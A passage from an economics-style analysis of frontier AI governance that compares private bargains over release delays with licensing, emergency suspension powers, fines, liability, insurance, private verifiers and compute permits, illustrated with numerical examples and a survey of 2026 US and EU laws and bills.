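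Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. The provider may invest too little, because it trains the model before it negotiates fees and so may get back only part of what its customers gain. If $30 million of training would save the agencies $50 million, but the provider can raise its fees by only $25 million, it loses $5 million on the training.

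Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level raises investment whether it applies to the provider or to the agencies. A weak standard for the second company in the chain therefore doesn't backfire, as it does in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's omission of competition and bargaining over fees. Very strict standards could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

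Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only accidents that harm the provider's customers. If criminals use A's model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have bought anything from A, in which case it has no fee to withhold or contract to renegotiate. It may not know which model the criminals used. A's customers won't necessarily argue on its behalf. They want a model that doesn't embarrass them or leak their data, but they gain little if it refuses to help an attacker, and they may prefer one that refuses fewer requests. Market pressure can therefore make a model safer for its users without better protecting bystanders.

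### Who could bargain for the public

A government can represent bystanders without asking each of them to sign, which avoids the problem that Mailath and Postlewaite describe. Dixit and Olson also outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. But the government needs a reasonable estimate of h, and A holds much of the evidence about danger.

Paying developers to delay releases could also encourage them to prepare alarming models just to collect the payment. If the government paid $500 million for each delay, and a developer could prepare such a model for $200 million, the developer could profit from models it never meant to release. Charging developers for permission to release would avoid this, but the government would first need the legal right to block a release.

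Liability law doesn't require a negotiation. If A must pay for all the harm its model does, waiting spares it damages of h, so the net cost of a delay falls from c to c − h. This works only if victims can prove which model hurt them, courts award the full loss, and the developer has enough money to pay. When individual losses are small, victims also need some form of joint lawsuit. If ten million people lose $30 each, their claims total $300 million, but hardly any of them would sue alone.

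Some of the people at risk live in other countries. Suppose a release would do $1 billion of harm, $300 million of it at home, and a delay would cost A $400 million. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will allow the release. Governments could agree to count one another's losses, but each would then have a reason to stay out and let others bear the cost. Shinohara gives the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as an example of how much can depend on one participant. The Protocol could not take effect without Russia, and the European Union had to negotiate with Russia to secure its ratification.

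## When an imperfect regulator does better or worse than a bargain

A government can decide on behalf of everyone at risk from a release, but it may decide badly. An ideal authority could at least copy the result of any private negotiation. Real authorities fall short of that ideal, but private bargains have defects too.

### An official who knows only the averages

Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, observes that some economists dismiss the Coase theorem as a tautology, because if people negotiate efficiently, every outcome will be efficient. He asks whether it could hold as the more modest claim that property rights are more efficient than some reasonable alternative. One alternative is an official with limited information, whom he calls a "bumbling bureaucrat".

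Maskin's *The Invisible Hand and Externalities* (1994) restates Farrell's argument using an apple-grower who benefits from a neighbour's bees but doesn't know what they cost to keep. The grower offers less than another bee is worth to him, so some worthwhile deals fail, as they do between A and B. Farrell concluded that the government has a role. It could impose the expected-externality payments of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, which would restore efficiency but might leave one party worse off than with no agreement.

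An official can sometimes do better than a bargain with much less information than those payments require. Suppose a delay still costs A anything up to $1 billion, but B's loss is now uniform between $500 million and $1.5 billion. If A may release freely and B makes one final offer to pay A to delay, B does best to offer half its loss. The expected gain from bargaining is about $406 million per release. An official who knows only the two averages would order a delay every time, for an expected gain of $500 million.

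The official could do better by giving B the right to block and letting A make an offer for permission. That raises the expected gain to $516 million, close to the first best of $521 million. If a deal affects only the two parties and both can refuse it, bargaining never does worse on average than leaving the initial rights in place. In this example, the official beats the first bargain only because the right started with the wrong developer.

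Klibanoff and Poitevin (2022) similarly say that private information hampers both a regulator and bargaining parties, and that the two approaches differ mainly in whether the centre keeps the property rights or assigns them to the parties. Robson and Skaperdas (2002), in *Costly Enforcement of Property Rights and the Coase Theorem*, say that simple information is only sometimes enough for a poorly informed official to tell which allocation is better, and that little more can be said in general.

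Maskin attributes Farrell's problem to monopoly power rather than externalities. The apple-grower can offer less than the bees' visits are worth to him because he is the only buyer. With many beekeepers and apple-growers, and bees that visit only the orchards of those who pay, a single price gives a nearly efficient result without government intervention. This is a good answer to Farrell in theory, but a delay of A's model has only one seller.

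Maskin also accepts that the state must intervene when nobody can be excluded from a benefit. He would make those who stay out of a contract pay the same fee as those who sign it, so the government wouldn't have to value the benefit itself. In the example of the three rivals who each save $750 million from a delay that costs A $1 billion, if two agreed to pay $500 million each, the third would owe $500 million as well. It would rather sign, because it would pay only $333 million if all three signed and shared the cost.

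But with so few parties, two incumbents could set a high fee and use it to make a newcomer pay for a delay it didn't want. Maskin also assumes that the parties pick the contract with the largest total gain, though he acknowledges that they may need institutions or traditions to do so.

### Adding the harm to the public

If a release also harms the public, a bargain may no longer improve on its starting point. The two-developer example illustrates how this affects the comparison, though its numbers are not estimates for real developers. Both c and v are again uniform between zero and $1 billion, and a delay spares the public a known harm, h. Gains below are averages per release, compared with always releasing, and the formulas are in billions of dollars.

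Under compulsory delay, A loses 1/2 on average and B gains 1/2, so these cancel and the expected gain is

h.

If A may release freely, the best possible bargain gains the developers 9/64 and delays 9/32 of releases. The total is therefore

9/64 + 9h/32.

If B may block, the developers again gain 9/64 from their deals, but the release is delayed 23/32 of the time, so the total is

9/64 + 23h/32.

In the first best, A delays whenever c is less than v + h. Let d be c − v, which has density 1 − |d| between −1 and 1. A delay gains h − d, so the expected gain is the integral of (h − d)(1 − |d|) from −1 to h. The part below zero contributes 1/6 + h/2. For h up to 1, the part above zero contributes h²/2 − h³/6, which gives

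1/6 + h/2 + h²/2 − h³/6.

The last two rows of the table compare each bargain with the first best, which an ideal authority that knew h could reach. These rows therefore show how much an actual authority could lose through errors and running costs before the bargain became preferable.

| Millions of dollars per release | h = 0 | h = 100 | h = 300 | h = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory delay | 0 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
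| Bargain when A may release | 141 | 169 | 225 | 309 |
| Bargain when B may block | 141 | 213 | 356 | 572 |
| First best | 167 | 222 | 357 | 611 |
| Tolerable loss from error, against the first bargain | 26 | 53 | 132 | 301 |
| Tolerable loss from error, against the second bargain | 26 | 9 | 1 | 39 |

Compulsory delay beats the first bargain once h exceeds 9/46, or about $196 million, because it would add delays in 23/32 of cases and these cost the developers about $196 million each on average. It beats the second bargain only once h exceeds $500 million, because it stops B from selling permissions, each of which gains the developers $500 million on average and costs the public h.

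The second bargain does well when harm is moderate. When B may block, A buys permission only if c is at least v + 1/4, which is the efficient rule if h is $250 million. This is a coincidence. Private information makes B too reluctant to sell, which happens to protect the public by the right amount. The negotiation would provide no more protection if h were ten times larger.

An authority can make fairly large errors and still do better than the first bargain. Suppose h is $300 million and the authority gets honest reports of c and v but thinks h is $500 million. It orders too many delays, but loses only about $11 million per release because the costs and benefits of the extra delays are nearly equal. If it ignored h completely, it would lose about $41 million, still well below the first bargain's $132 million. With either mistake, it would do worse than the second bargain.

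If h is uncertain, the first three rules depend on its average. A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage gives an average h of $1 billion. Compulsory delay then gains $1 billion, compared with $859 million for the second bargain and $422 million for the first. A small disagreement about the chance of a disaster could therefore change which arrangement looks best.

The table also assumes that the developers bargain as well as theory allows. *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) found in laboratory experiments that private information made two-person bargaining significantly less efficient, and that talks often broke down.

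Preparing for a dispute is expensive even when both sides know the stakes. In Robson and Skaperdas's model, each party spends money to improve its chances in court and its bargaining position, even if they then settle. Suppose a release is worth $300 million to A and costs B $700 million, each side's chance of winning rises with its share of the spending, and a trial would double the legal costs. In the simplest version of the model, each side spends about $83 million before settling if the law favours neither, and $30 million if it favours one side nine to one. Licensing has legal costs too, since A can challenge a refusal.

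### Fixed delays or charges

An official who doesn't know A's costs could still use them by charging for a release and letting A decide. Suppose the charge is B's average loss plus the harm to the public, or 1/2 + h. A delays whenever c is below the charge, and the expected gain is

(1/2 + h)² / 2,

as long as h is at most 1/2. This is already better than the first bargain once h exceeds about $63 million, although the official learns nothing from B. At an h of $300 million, it gains $320 million, which is $36 million less than the second bargain.

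Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that whether a charge works better than a direct order depends on how quickly costs and benefits change. Suppose that after t months of delay, a further month is worth $(300 − nt) million to others and costs A $(100 + mt) million. Only A knows whether its costs are $20 million a month higher or lower than this. The official can either fix the length of the delay or charge A for each month it cuts from the delay.

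If n is 10 and m is 40, the benefit of each extra month of delay falls slowly and the cost rises quickly. The best fixed delay is four months, with an expected net gain of $400 million. With a charge of $260 million a month, A would wait 3.5 months if its costs were high and 4.5 if they were low. The charge does better than the fixed delay by about $4 million because A adjusts the delay to its true costs.

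If n is 40 and m is 10, the best fixed delay is still four months and gains $400 million. But the right charge is now $140 million a month, and A would wait either two months or six. A two-month wait leaves out valuable testing, and the last two months of a six-month wait are worth little, so the charge gains $60 million less than the fixed delay.

In general, the advantage of the charge is

σ²(m − n) / (2m²),

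where σ is the standard deviation of A's monthly cost, here $20 million. Weitzman's rule seems to favour fixed delays for safety testing. If a standard set of tests takes four months, a two-month delay may miss serious faults and a sixth month may find very little. A charge is better suited to a delay whose benefit stays fairly constant, such as one that gives software companies more time to fix weaknesses that a model could exploit.

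If the most dangerous models are also the most expensive to delay, a charge produces the shortest delays for the models that should be delayed longest. The authority could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum testing period and charging developers for skipping any months beyond it.

Developers would face the same choice if they agreed on a pause before they knew their costs. They could renegotiate a fixed pause that turned out badly, which an agency might find harder, but each would then have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

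### Hiding ability to avoid tighter rules

A developer that shows it can test a model thoroughly in one month may face a stricter deadline for the next model. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives capable developers a reason to understate their ability.

In the earlier menu of delays and payments, each month of delay costs A either $100 million or $200 million. If the cost is $100 million, A should wait three months, and the authority must let it keep $200 million for reporting its costs truthfully.

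If a low-cost A expects three more releases like this one, admitting its costs now means the authority will pay only $100 million a month on those releases, and A will lose the chance to keep $200 million on each. To admit its low costs now, it would need $800 million on top of its $300 million in costs. But a high-cost A would also claim low costs to get this $1.1 billion, because it could spend $600 million on a three-month wait, keep $500 million and refuse the low rates for later models.

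The authority could solve the problem by promising to keep the same terms for all four releases. A would then need to keep only $200 million per release if its costs were low. But the authority would be tempted to break the promise as soon as it learned A's costs, so it might need a law or contract that bound it for several years.

Another option is to base A's requirements on what other developers achieve. A's honesty would then tighten its rivals' rules but not its own. This works well for regulated utilities, where many similar local companies can be compared. But a handful of frontier developers could agree to be equally slow, and their models and costs may not be comparable.

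Private bargaining has a ratchet effect too. If A accepts a low price for one delay, B will offer less for the next, so A has a reason to reject a good early offer even though B can't force it to accept the later one. An authority that could compel A could stop a high-cost developer from taking the money and then refusing later terms, but it would still need to persuade a low-cost developer to reveal that its costs are low.

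### Officials who serve the companies they regulate

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency favours the companies it is supposed to control. Suppose a release is worth $300 million to A and does $2 billion of harm, spread evenly over 100 million people. A would spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists, while each person stands to lose $20 and would probably do nothing. Officials may also depend on A for technical advice and may hope to work there later.

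The harm from capture depends on whom the officials favour. In the two-developer example, officials who served A alone would permit every release, and the expected gain would be zero, which is worse than under either bargain. Officials who served both A and B would ignore h but still delay whenever v exceeded c. The expected gain would then be 1/6 + h/2, which beats the first bargain at every level of h and the second until h reaches about $119 million. Even a captured agency can therefore improve on a bargain in which A starts with the right, as long as its captors have opposing interests and both report honestly to it.

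If B captured the agency, it would have A's releases blocked. The expected gain would be h, the same as under compulsory delay. This could be good if A's models were very dangerous. But if B mainly wanted to protect its profits from a cheaper rival, the block could do everyone else more harm than good on average.

One response is to give officials less discretion. Supervision gives them powers to gather information and considerable freedom to act. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that supervision is justified only if no other form of regulation can meet the objective, supervision could meet it, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

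The two-developer example supports this only in part. When h is $600 million, a rule that delays every release gains $600 million, and perfect discretion adds only $11 million. When h is $100 million, perfect discretion adds $122 million. So discretion is worth least when every model is known to be very dangerous. The argument for supervisors is stronger if some models are dangerous and others aren't, because somebody then has to tell them apart, and a fixed list of tests may soon be out of date.

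Favouritism would be easier to spot if the regulator published its reasons for each decision and outsiders had a right to challenge it. Banning officials from joining companies they had recently regulated would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer, but it could make it harder to hire people who understand the models.

A private agreement can neglect the public without being captured, because the developers write it themselves. Companies can also influence the auditors and evaluators they pay for. Capture is a reason to prefer a bargain only if the agency is more biased than the agreement would have been, as it would be if A controlled the agency completely.

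### Promises that a later government can break

Licensing works best if developers believe that the authority will keep its commitments. Suppose developer A must spend $300 million on safeguards to qualify for a licence that will earn it $500 million. If A thinks there is more than a 40% chance that a new government will cancel the licence before it earns anything, A won't spend the money.

A might also expect a later government to weaken the rules. A would then have a reason to postpone spending on safeguards and to lobby for weaker rules. Both kinds of uncertainty reduce safety work, even if neither government has changed anything yet.

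The authority could promise to compensate a developer if it withdrew a licence for any reason other than new evidence that the model was more dangerous than the tests suggested. A promise never to withdraw a licence would be a mistake, because the authority must be able to act on such evidence. With full compensation, A would make its $300 million investment no matter how likely it thought a change of policy was. The law would need to define what counts as new evidence of danger, or officials could use that exception to avoid paying.

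*Privatization, Information and Incentives* (1987) argues that public and private provision differ mainly in how hard it is for a government to intervene in production. If private ownership makes intervention harder, a contract between A and B might also be harder for a new minister to undo than an agency's policy. But a government that can cancel a licence can usually also prohibit a contract or challenge it under antitrust law.

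Developers go back on promises too, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, and courts might not enforce a contract between rivals.

### Developers that move abroad

Even an authority that can compel every developer within its borders may cause some to leave. Suppose A could move for $500 million and then release its model freely. If the authority ordered a delay that cost A $700 million, A would move. The public would still face the danger from the release, and the $500 million would be wasted.

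Charging slightly less than $500 million for release would keep developer A from moving. A would delay whenever delay cost it less than the charge, and otherwise pay and release from its current location. In the two-developer example, the expected gain would be about $125 million plus h/2. If h is $300 million, the gain is about $275 million, which is better than the first bargain but worse than the second.

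However, the figure for the second bargain holds only if A can't escape B's right to block either. If A could avoid an official's order by moving, it could probably avoid B's block too, so it would pay less for B's permission. Only the first bargain requires no power over A before A signs, although B would still need a court that could enforce the bargain against A afterwards.

The authority can make moving less useful by licensing sales to customers in its territory, wherever the developer has its offices. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the coming AI rules, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. One episode is weak evidence, but a developer that leaves a large market loses revenue. The threat to leave is more credible for research and internal use, which don't need local customers.

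Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by weakening safety rules to stay ahead. According to figures published in 2025, the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead is likely to be short. He also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. He cites, among other research, a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness.

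Abiri advocates a policy, and his evidence is mixed. If a rival is only months behind, a two-month delay could use up much of a developer's lead, which gives the developer more reason to resist the delay. Environmental rules also mostly raise the cost of production, whereas an AI licence might stop a product from going on sale. The small effects in the 2017 review therefore don't show that strict licensing would have small effects too.

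Agreements among countries would reduce what developers gain by moving abroad, but each government might want to attract the developers that others drove away. Private agreements face a similar problem when a new developer starts up outside the group. A regulator in a large market can at least deny the newcomer access to that market, while developers that jointly refused to deal with the newcomer could be breaking antitrust law.

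### How large a fine can be

If developers can leave a scheme or decline to join it, the authority can't rely on the threat of an enormous fine. Inspectors make mistakes, and an honest developer that fears a false accusation may stay out.

Suppose membership of a scheme is worth W to a developer, perhaps because members can sell to the government. Following the rules costs k. Secretly breaking them saves k and brings a further gain g, after the cost of hiding the violation. The authority fines a cheat F with probability p and an honest member F with a smaller probability q. The developer's expected payoffs are:

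| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Join and follow the rules | W − k − qF |
| Join and cheat | W + g − pF |
| Stay out | 0 |

Honesty is better than cheating only if

F > (k + g) / (p − q).

Honest membership is better than staying out only if

F < (W − k) / q.

Suppose membership is worth $500 million, compliance costs $200 million and cheating brings a further $100 million. If the authority catches half of all cheats and wrongly fines 5% of honest members, the fine must be more than about $667 million but less than $6 billion. If it catches only 20% of cheats and wrongly fines 10% of honest members, both limits are $3 billion, so no fine works.

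Some fine satisfies both conditions only if

q / p < (W − k) / (W + g).

With these numbers, the chance of fining an honest developer must be less than half the chance of fining a cheat. If inspections don't meet this condition, a larger fine won't help, because it drives away honest developers before it deters dishonest ones.

Better detection helps more reliably. If the authority caught 80% of cheats and still wrongly fined 5% of honest members, the smallest fine that deters cheating would fall from $667 million to $400 million. The lower fine also matters when developers have little money. A start-up with $500 million to lose would treat any larger fine as a $500 million one, so it would cheat if deterrence required $667 million but comply if it required $400 million.

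Suppose appeals cut wrongful fines from 5% to 1% but let enough cheats escape that the authority fines only 40% of them. The lower limit on the fine rises to about $769 million, and the upper limit rises to $30 billion. A wealthy developer would find the scheme safer to join and still have reason to comply, but a poorer one might have too little at stake for the larger fine to deter it.

Under a compulsory licence, the upper limit on fines depends on how much developers would lose by leaving the country or the market, rather than on the value of voluntary membership. If they would lose a great deal, the authority can impose larger fines without driving out honest developers, though wrongful fines would still be unfair and would discourage investment.

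A private agreement must meet the same two conditions, but its members may have fewer ways to meet them. They can't search a rival's offices without its consent, so p may be low. Courts in the United States and England also generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is far out of proportion to the harm from a breach or the interest it is meant to protect. If A's secret violation would cost B $200 million, a contract that fined A $3 billion might be unenforceable, even if no smaller sum would deter A.

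## Public licences combined with private dealing, in law and in proposals

In early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required a frontier developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, so A holds the right in the two-developer example. Lawmakers have mostly limited that right by requiring developers to disclose more, and some also want officials to be able to stop a dangerous model. Several proposals would give private companies part of a licensing authority's work.

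### Who may release a model in December 2026

Among Western authorities, the European Commission has the strongest powers in force. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need approval before they start selling a model.

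Three American states have passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. Brookings describes California as choosing disclosure over direct control or limits on capabilities, and the same is broadly true of the other two states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. These laws disclose some of what A knows to outsiders, but they give officials no specific power to block a model if a report alarms them.

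California may go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November 2026 under which the state would set baseline standards and could order an emergency shutdown. Developers would also need independent testing both during training and before release.

The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asks but does not require developers to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full public release, as Burg and Worcester (2026) report in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The White House accord that six technology executives signed in September is also voluntary. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it deals largely with internal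 and external safety auditors and leaves room for later regulation.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none has become law. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Its sponsors developed the narrower FRONTIER Act from it and introduced it in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The Senate draft has no published text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays its terms from a Reuters report. The table also includes the draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

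| Proposal | Permission needed? | What developers would disclose | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | No | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, accidents | No blocking power among its main requirements |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but large developers must register and pay a fee | The same, plus audit results and risks from internal use | The Commerce Secretary, for limited periods |
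| Senate draft | Apparently not | Not settled | The government, subject to challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Safety plans, reports on new models, incidents | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, for certain advanced models | Models would be open to inspection before release | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Only the Sanders–Casar bill would create a licence. Most of the others would leave A with the right to release and let an official or judge suspend it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under a licence, A has a reason to produce reassuring evidence, because it can't release until the authority is satisfied. Under an emergency power, A can release unless someone shows that the model is too dangerous, so it gains from withholding worrying results.

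### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would also have to contribute in one of several specified ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. A release that threatened $900 million in damage and no injuries wouldn't qualify, even if delaying it would cost little.

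A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing at the developer's request, and the developer could then go to court. These limits make it harder for officials to block a model to help its rivals. They also mean the government must quickly learn enough about a model to defend its decision.

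A developer that ignores an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation, or up to $900 million for one violation lasting 90 days. A developer earning more than $10 million a day from the model could still profit, so the bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations might matter more than the fine.

For the largest developers, private verifiers would judge whether safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model could pass this test even when delaying its release would be worthwhile. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm, and two more months of testing would cost developer A $300 million and remove half the harm. The model would pass without the extra testing, although the delay would bring a net gain of $700 million. A also knows more than the verifier about the benefits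 and has a reason to exaggerate them.

### Who reveals information, who pays and who can refuse

The FRONTIER Act uses private verifiers to inform a public authority. Other designs would rely on private companies to set terms, price risks or trade permissions.

| Design | Who reveals information | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market: developers must hire a licensed private overseer | The developer, to its overseer | The developer | A developer can reject one overseer, but not all of them |
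| Opt-in certification with protection from some lawsuits | Developers that join | Developers pay for certification, and some victims lose compensation | Any developer |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, to its insurer | The developer, through its premium | An insurer can refuse cover |
| Tradable compute permits | Bids show what computing power is worth, but not how dangerous a model is | Developers that buy permits | A holder can refuse to sell |
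| Voluntary agreement under threat of a law | Developers, if the agreement requires it | Developers, through what they concede | Any developer, but refusal makes a law more likely |

### Licensed private overseers

In the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that they can achieve those outcomes, and AI companies must hire a licensed regulator. The government then audits the private regulators.

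Hadfield and Clark propose a regulatory market because governments struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements, and the industry bodies that write technical standards don't answer to voters. Elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept, while private regulators would compete to find the best ways of controlling it. A regulator that found a cheaper way to detect the same danger could charge less and win clients. It could also work in several countries, with a licence from each.

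California has taken a step in this direction with SB 813, which Governor Newsom recently signed. The law creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety. Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on Newsom's November recommendations.

The danger is that developers will hire the most lenient overseer. Suppose an overseer earns $15 million a year in profit and values its licence at ten years' profit, or $150 million. Approving an unsafe model would bring it $20 million in extra business. It will refuse only if approval carries more than a 13% chance of losing its licence. If competition cuts its profit to $3 million a year, the licence is worth $30 million, and the chance must exceed 67%. So competition, which is meant to make overseers better, also makes them harder to discipline. Michael Keeley showed in 1990 that American banks similarly took more risks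 as competition made their charters less valuable.

The market for overseeing frontier developers would also have very few clients. If there were six, and an overseer worked for only one of them, it would find it hard to give that client bad news.

Clark and Hadfield (2020) discuss capture and collusion in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, the first version of their proposal. They draw lessons from credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and from the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the certification work. They find more hopeful lessons in private certification of medical devices and in the approved regulators of British legal services. The medical example is less reassuring because the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that sold breast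 implants filled with industrial silicone.

Changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make their reports much more accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. They reported in 2013 that these auditors routinely recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

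AI developers could likewise pay into a fund from which the government hired their overseers. Developers would no longer choose their overseers, but overseers could still compete if the government gave more work to those whose findings proved accurate when it checked them. A judgement about a frontier model would be harder to check than an emissions reading from a chimney, because two competent testers could reasonably disagree about the model.

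The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, and would let the government order another assessment to check the verifier's findings. But the developer would still choose its own verifier.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer ignored. This would encourage verifiers to report problems, but also to fill their reports with recommendations in case one later mattered.

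The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few companies might be willing to become verifiers, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But with it, verifiers' main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence, and catastrophes may be too rare to expose a careless verifier. Random checks therefore seem essential under this design.

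### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary system in which the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, but would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly.

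A developer would join if the protection were worth more to it than the cost of certification. If certification costs developer A $40 million and saves it $100 million in expected damages, A gains $60 million by joining. Society gains a net $10 million if A's safer practices prevent $50 million in harm, but loses $20 million if they prevent only $20 million, and A joins in either case.

The opposite mistake may be more likely, because a court may blame only the criminal who misused the model. Suppose misuse of A's model does $200 million in harm, but A expects to pay only $20 million of it. Certification would cost A $40 million and prevent $100 million of the harm, but A stays out because the legal protection would save it only $20 million. An opt-in scheme therefore needs fairly strong liability law to attract developers, even though it works by exempting them from that law.

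Victims could be worse off under the scheme even when it reduced total harm. In the first example, certification cuts the harm from $100 million to $50 million, but the victims bear the remaining $50 million instead of receiving compensation. Certified developers could pay into a public fund to cover some of those losses.

Ball's scheme gives developers more freedom than a regulatory market, because they can refuse certification. A badly designed standard therefore does less harm, since developers it doesn't suit can stay out. But the most dangerous developer may also stay out if it isn't afraid of lawsuits. Developers also have a reason to choose a lenient certifier, although they would risk losing their protection if the government later withdrew that certifier's authority.

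### Liability, regulation and insurance

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when to use liability and when to use regulation. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks, and it tends to be cheaper to run because courts become involved only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies can't pay for all the harm they might do, or when their victims might not sue. Frontier AI gives reasons to use both, since developers know more than officials about the risks but couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

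Shavell concluded that combining the two is often best. Suppose safety work at level s costs a developer s²/2 and prevents expected harm of Ds, in millions of dollars. The efficient level is then D. D is 10 for half of developers and 30 for the other half, but the regulator can't tell them apart.

If the regulator requires a level of 20 from everyone and there is no liability, half the developers do too much and half do too little, and the average loss compared with the first best is $50 million. With liability alone, if developers expect to pay for two thirds of the harm they do, they choose levels of about 7 and 20, and the average loss is about $28 million. Adding a minimum level of 10 reduces the loss to $25 million. The best standard is lower when there is also liability, because liability makes the more dangerous developers do more than the minimum.

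If developers expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm, liability alone leads them to choose levels of 1 and 3, and the average loss rises to about $203 million. The best rule is then to require a level of 20 again. Developers are much closer to this second case when the harm is catastrophic.

Compulsory insurance could give developers a financial reason to prevent harm they couldn't pay for. Suppose A has $500 million, and its release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. Without insurance, A expects to lose only $5 million. Better safeguards that cut the chance to 0.4% would reduce that expected loss by $3 million. An insurer that covered the full harm would have to charge at least $100 million, or $40 million with the better safeguards. A would then be willing to spend up to $60 million on them.

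An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to be strict, because it has to pay for the damage if it underestimates the danger. A developer would need to show the insurer its test results to get a low premium, and the insurer could insist on running its own tests.

This works only if the insurer has enough money. If it has $20 billion, it will treat a $1 trillion disaster as a $20 billion loss. It also has no record of past AI catastrophes to help it set a price, and a fault in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. If every insurer refused to cover A, they would in effect deny it a licence, perhaps for a model whose benefits outweighed its risks.

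Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident occurs. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, for an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same danger. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer would expect to pay the full $100 million. This would work only if minor accidents reliably indicated the risk of major ones, and if courts could estimate a danger that experts disagree about.

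Another model is American nuclear power, where reactor operators must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, up to a legal limit. Each operator therefore has money at stake in how safely the others run their plants.

A pool of this kind could bring some of the public's losses into private bargaining. In the earlier case, a delay would cost A $300 million and spare B only $200 million, but spare the public $2 billion. If A, B and eight other companies shared the public's losses equally, the delay would save each of them another $200 million. Its net cost to A would fall to $100 million and its value to B would rise to $400 million. This $300 million gap would be enough for a deal even in the second best, which requires a gap of at least $250 million. But A would pay only a tenth of the damage from its own model,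 so it would be less careful than if it could pay for all of it.

### Tradable permits for computing power

A government could also limit the total computing power that developers use for training and issue permits for that amount. Developers would need permits to train models, but could buy and sell the permits. The United States has used a similar system to reduce sulphur dioxide pollution from power stations.

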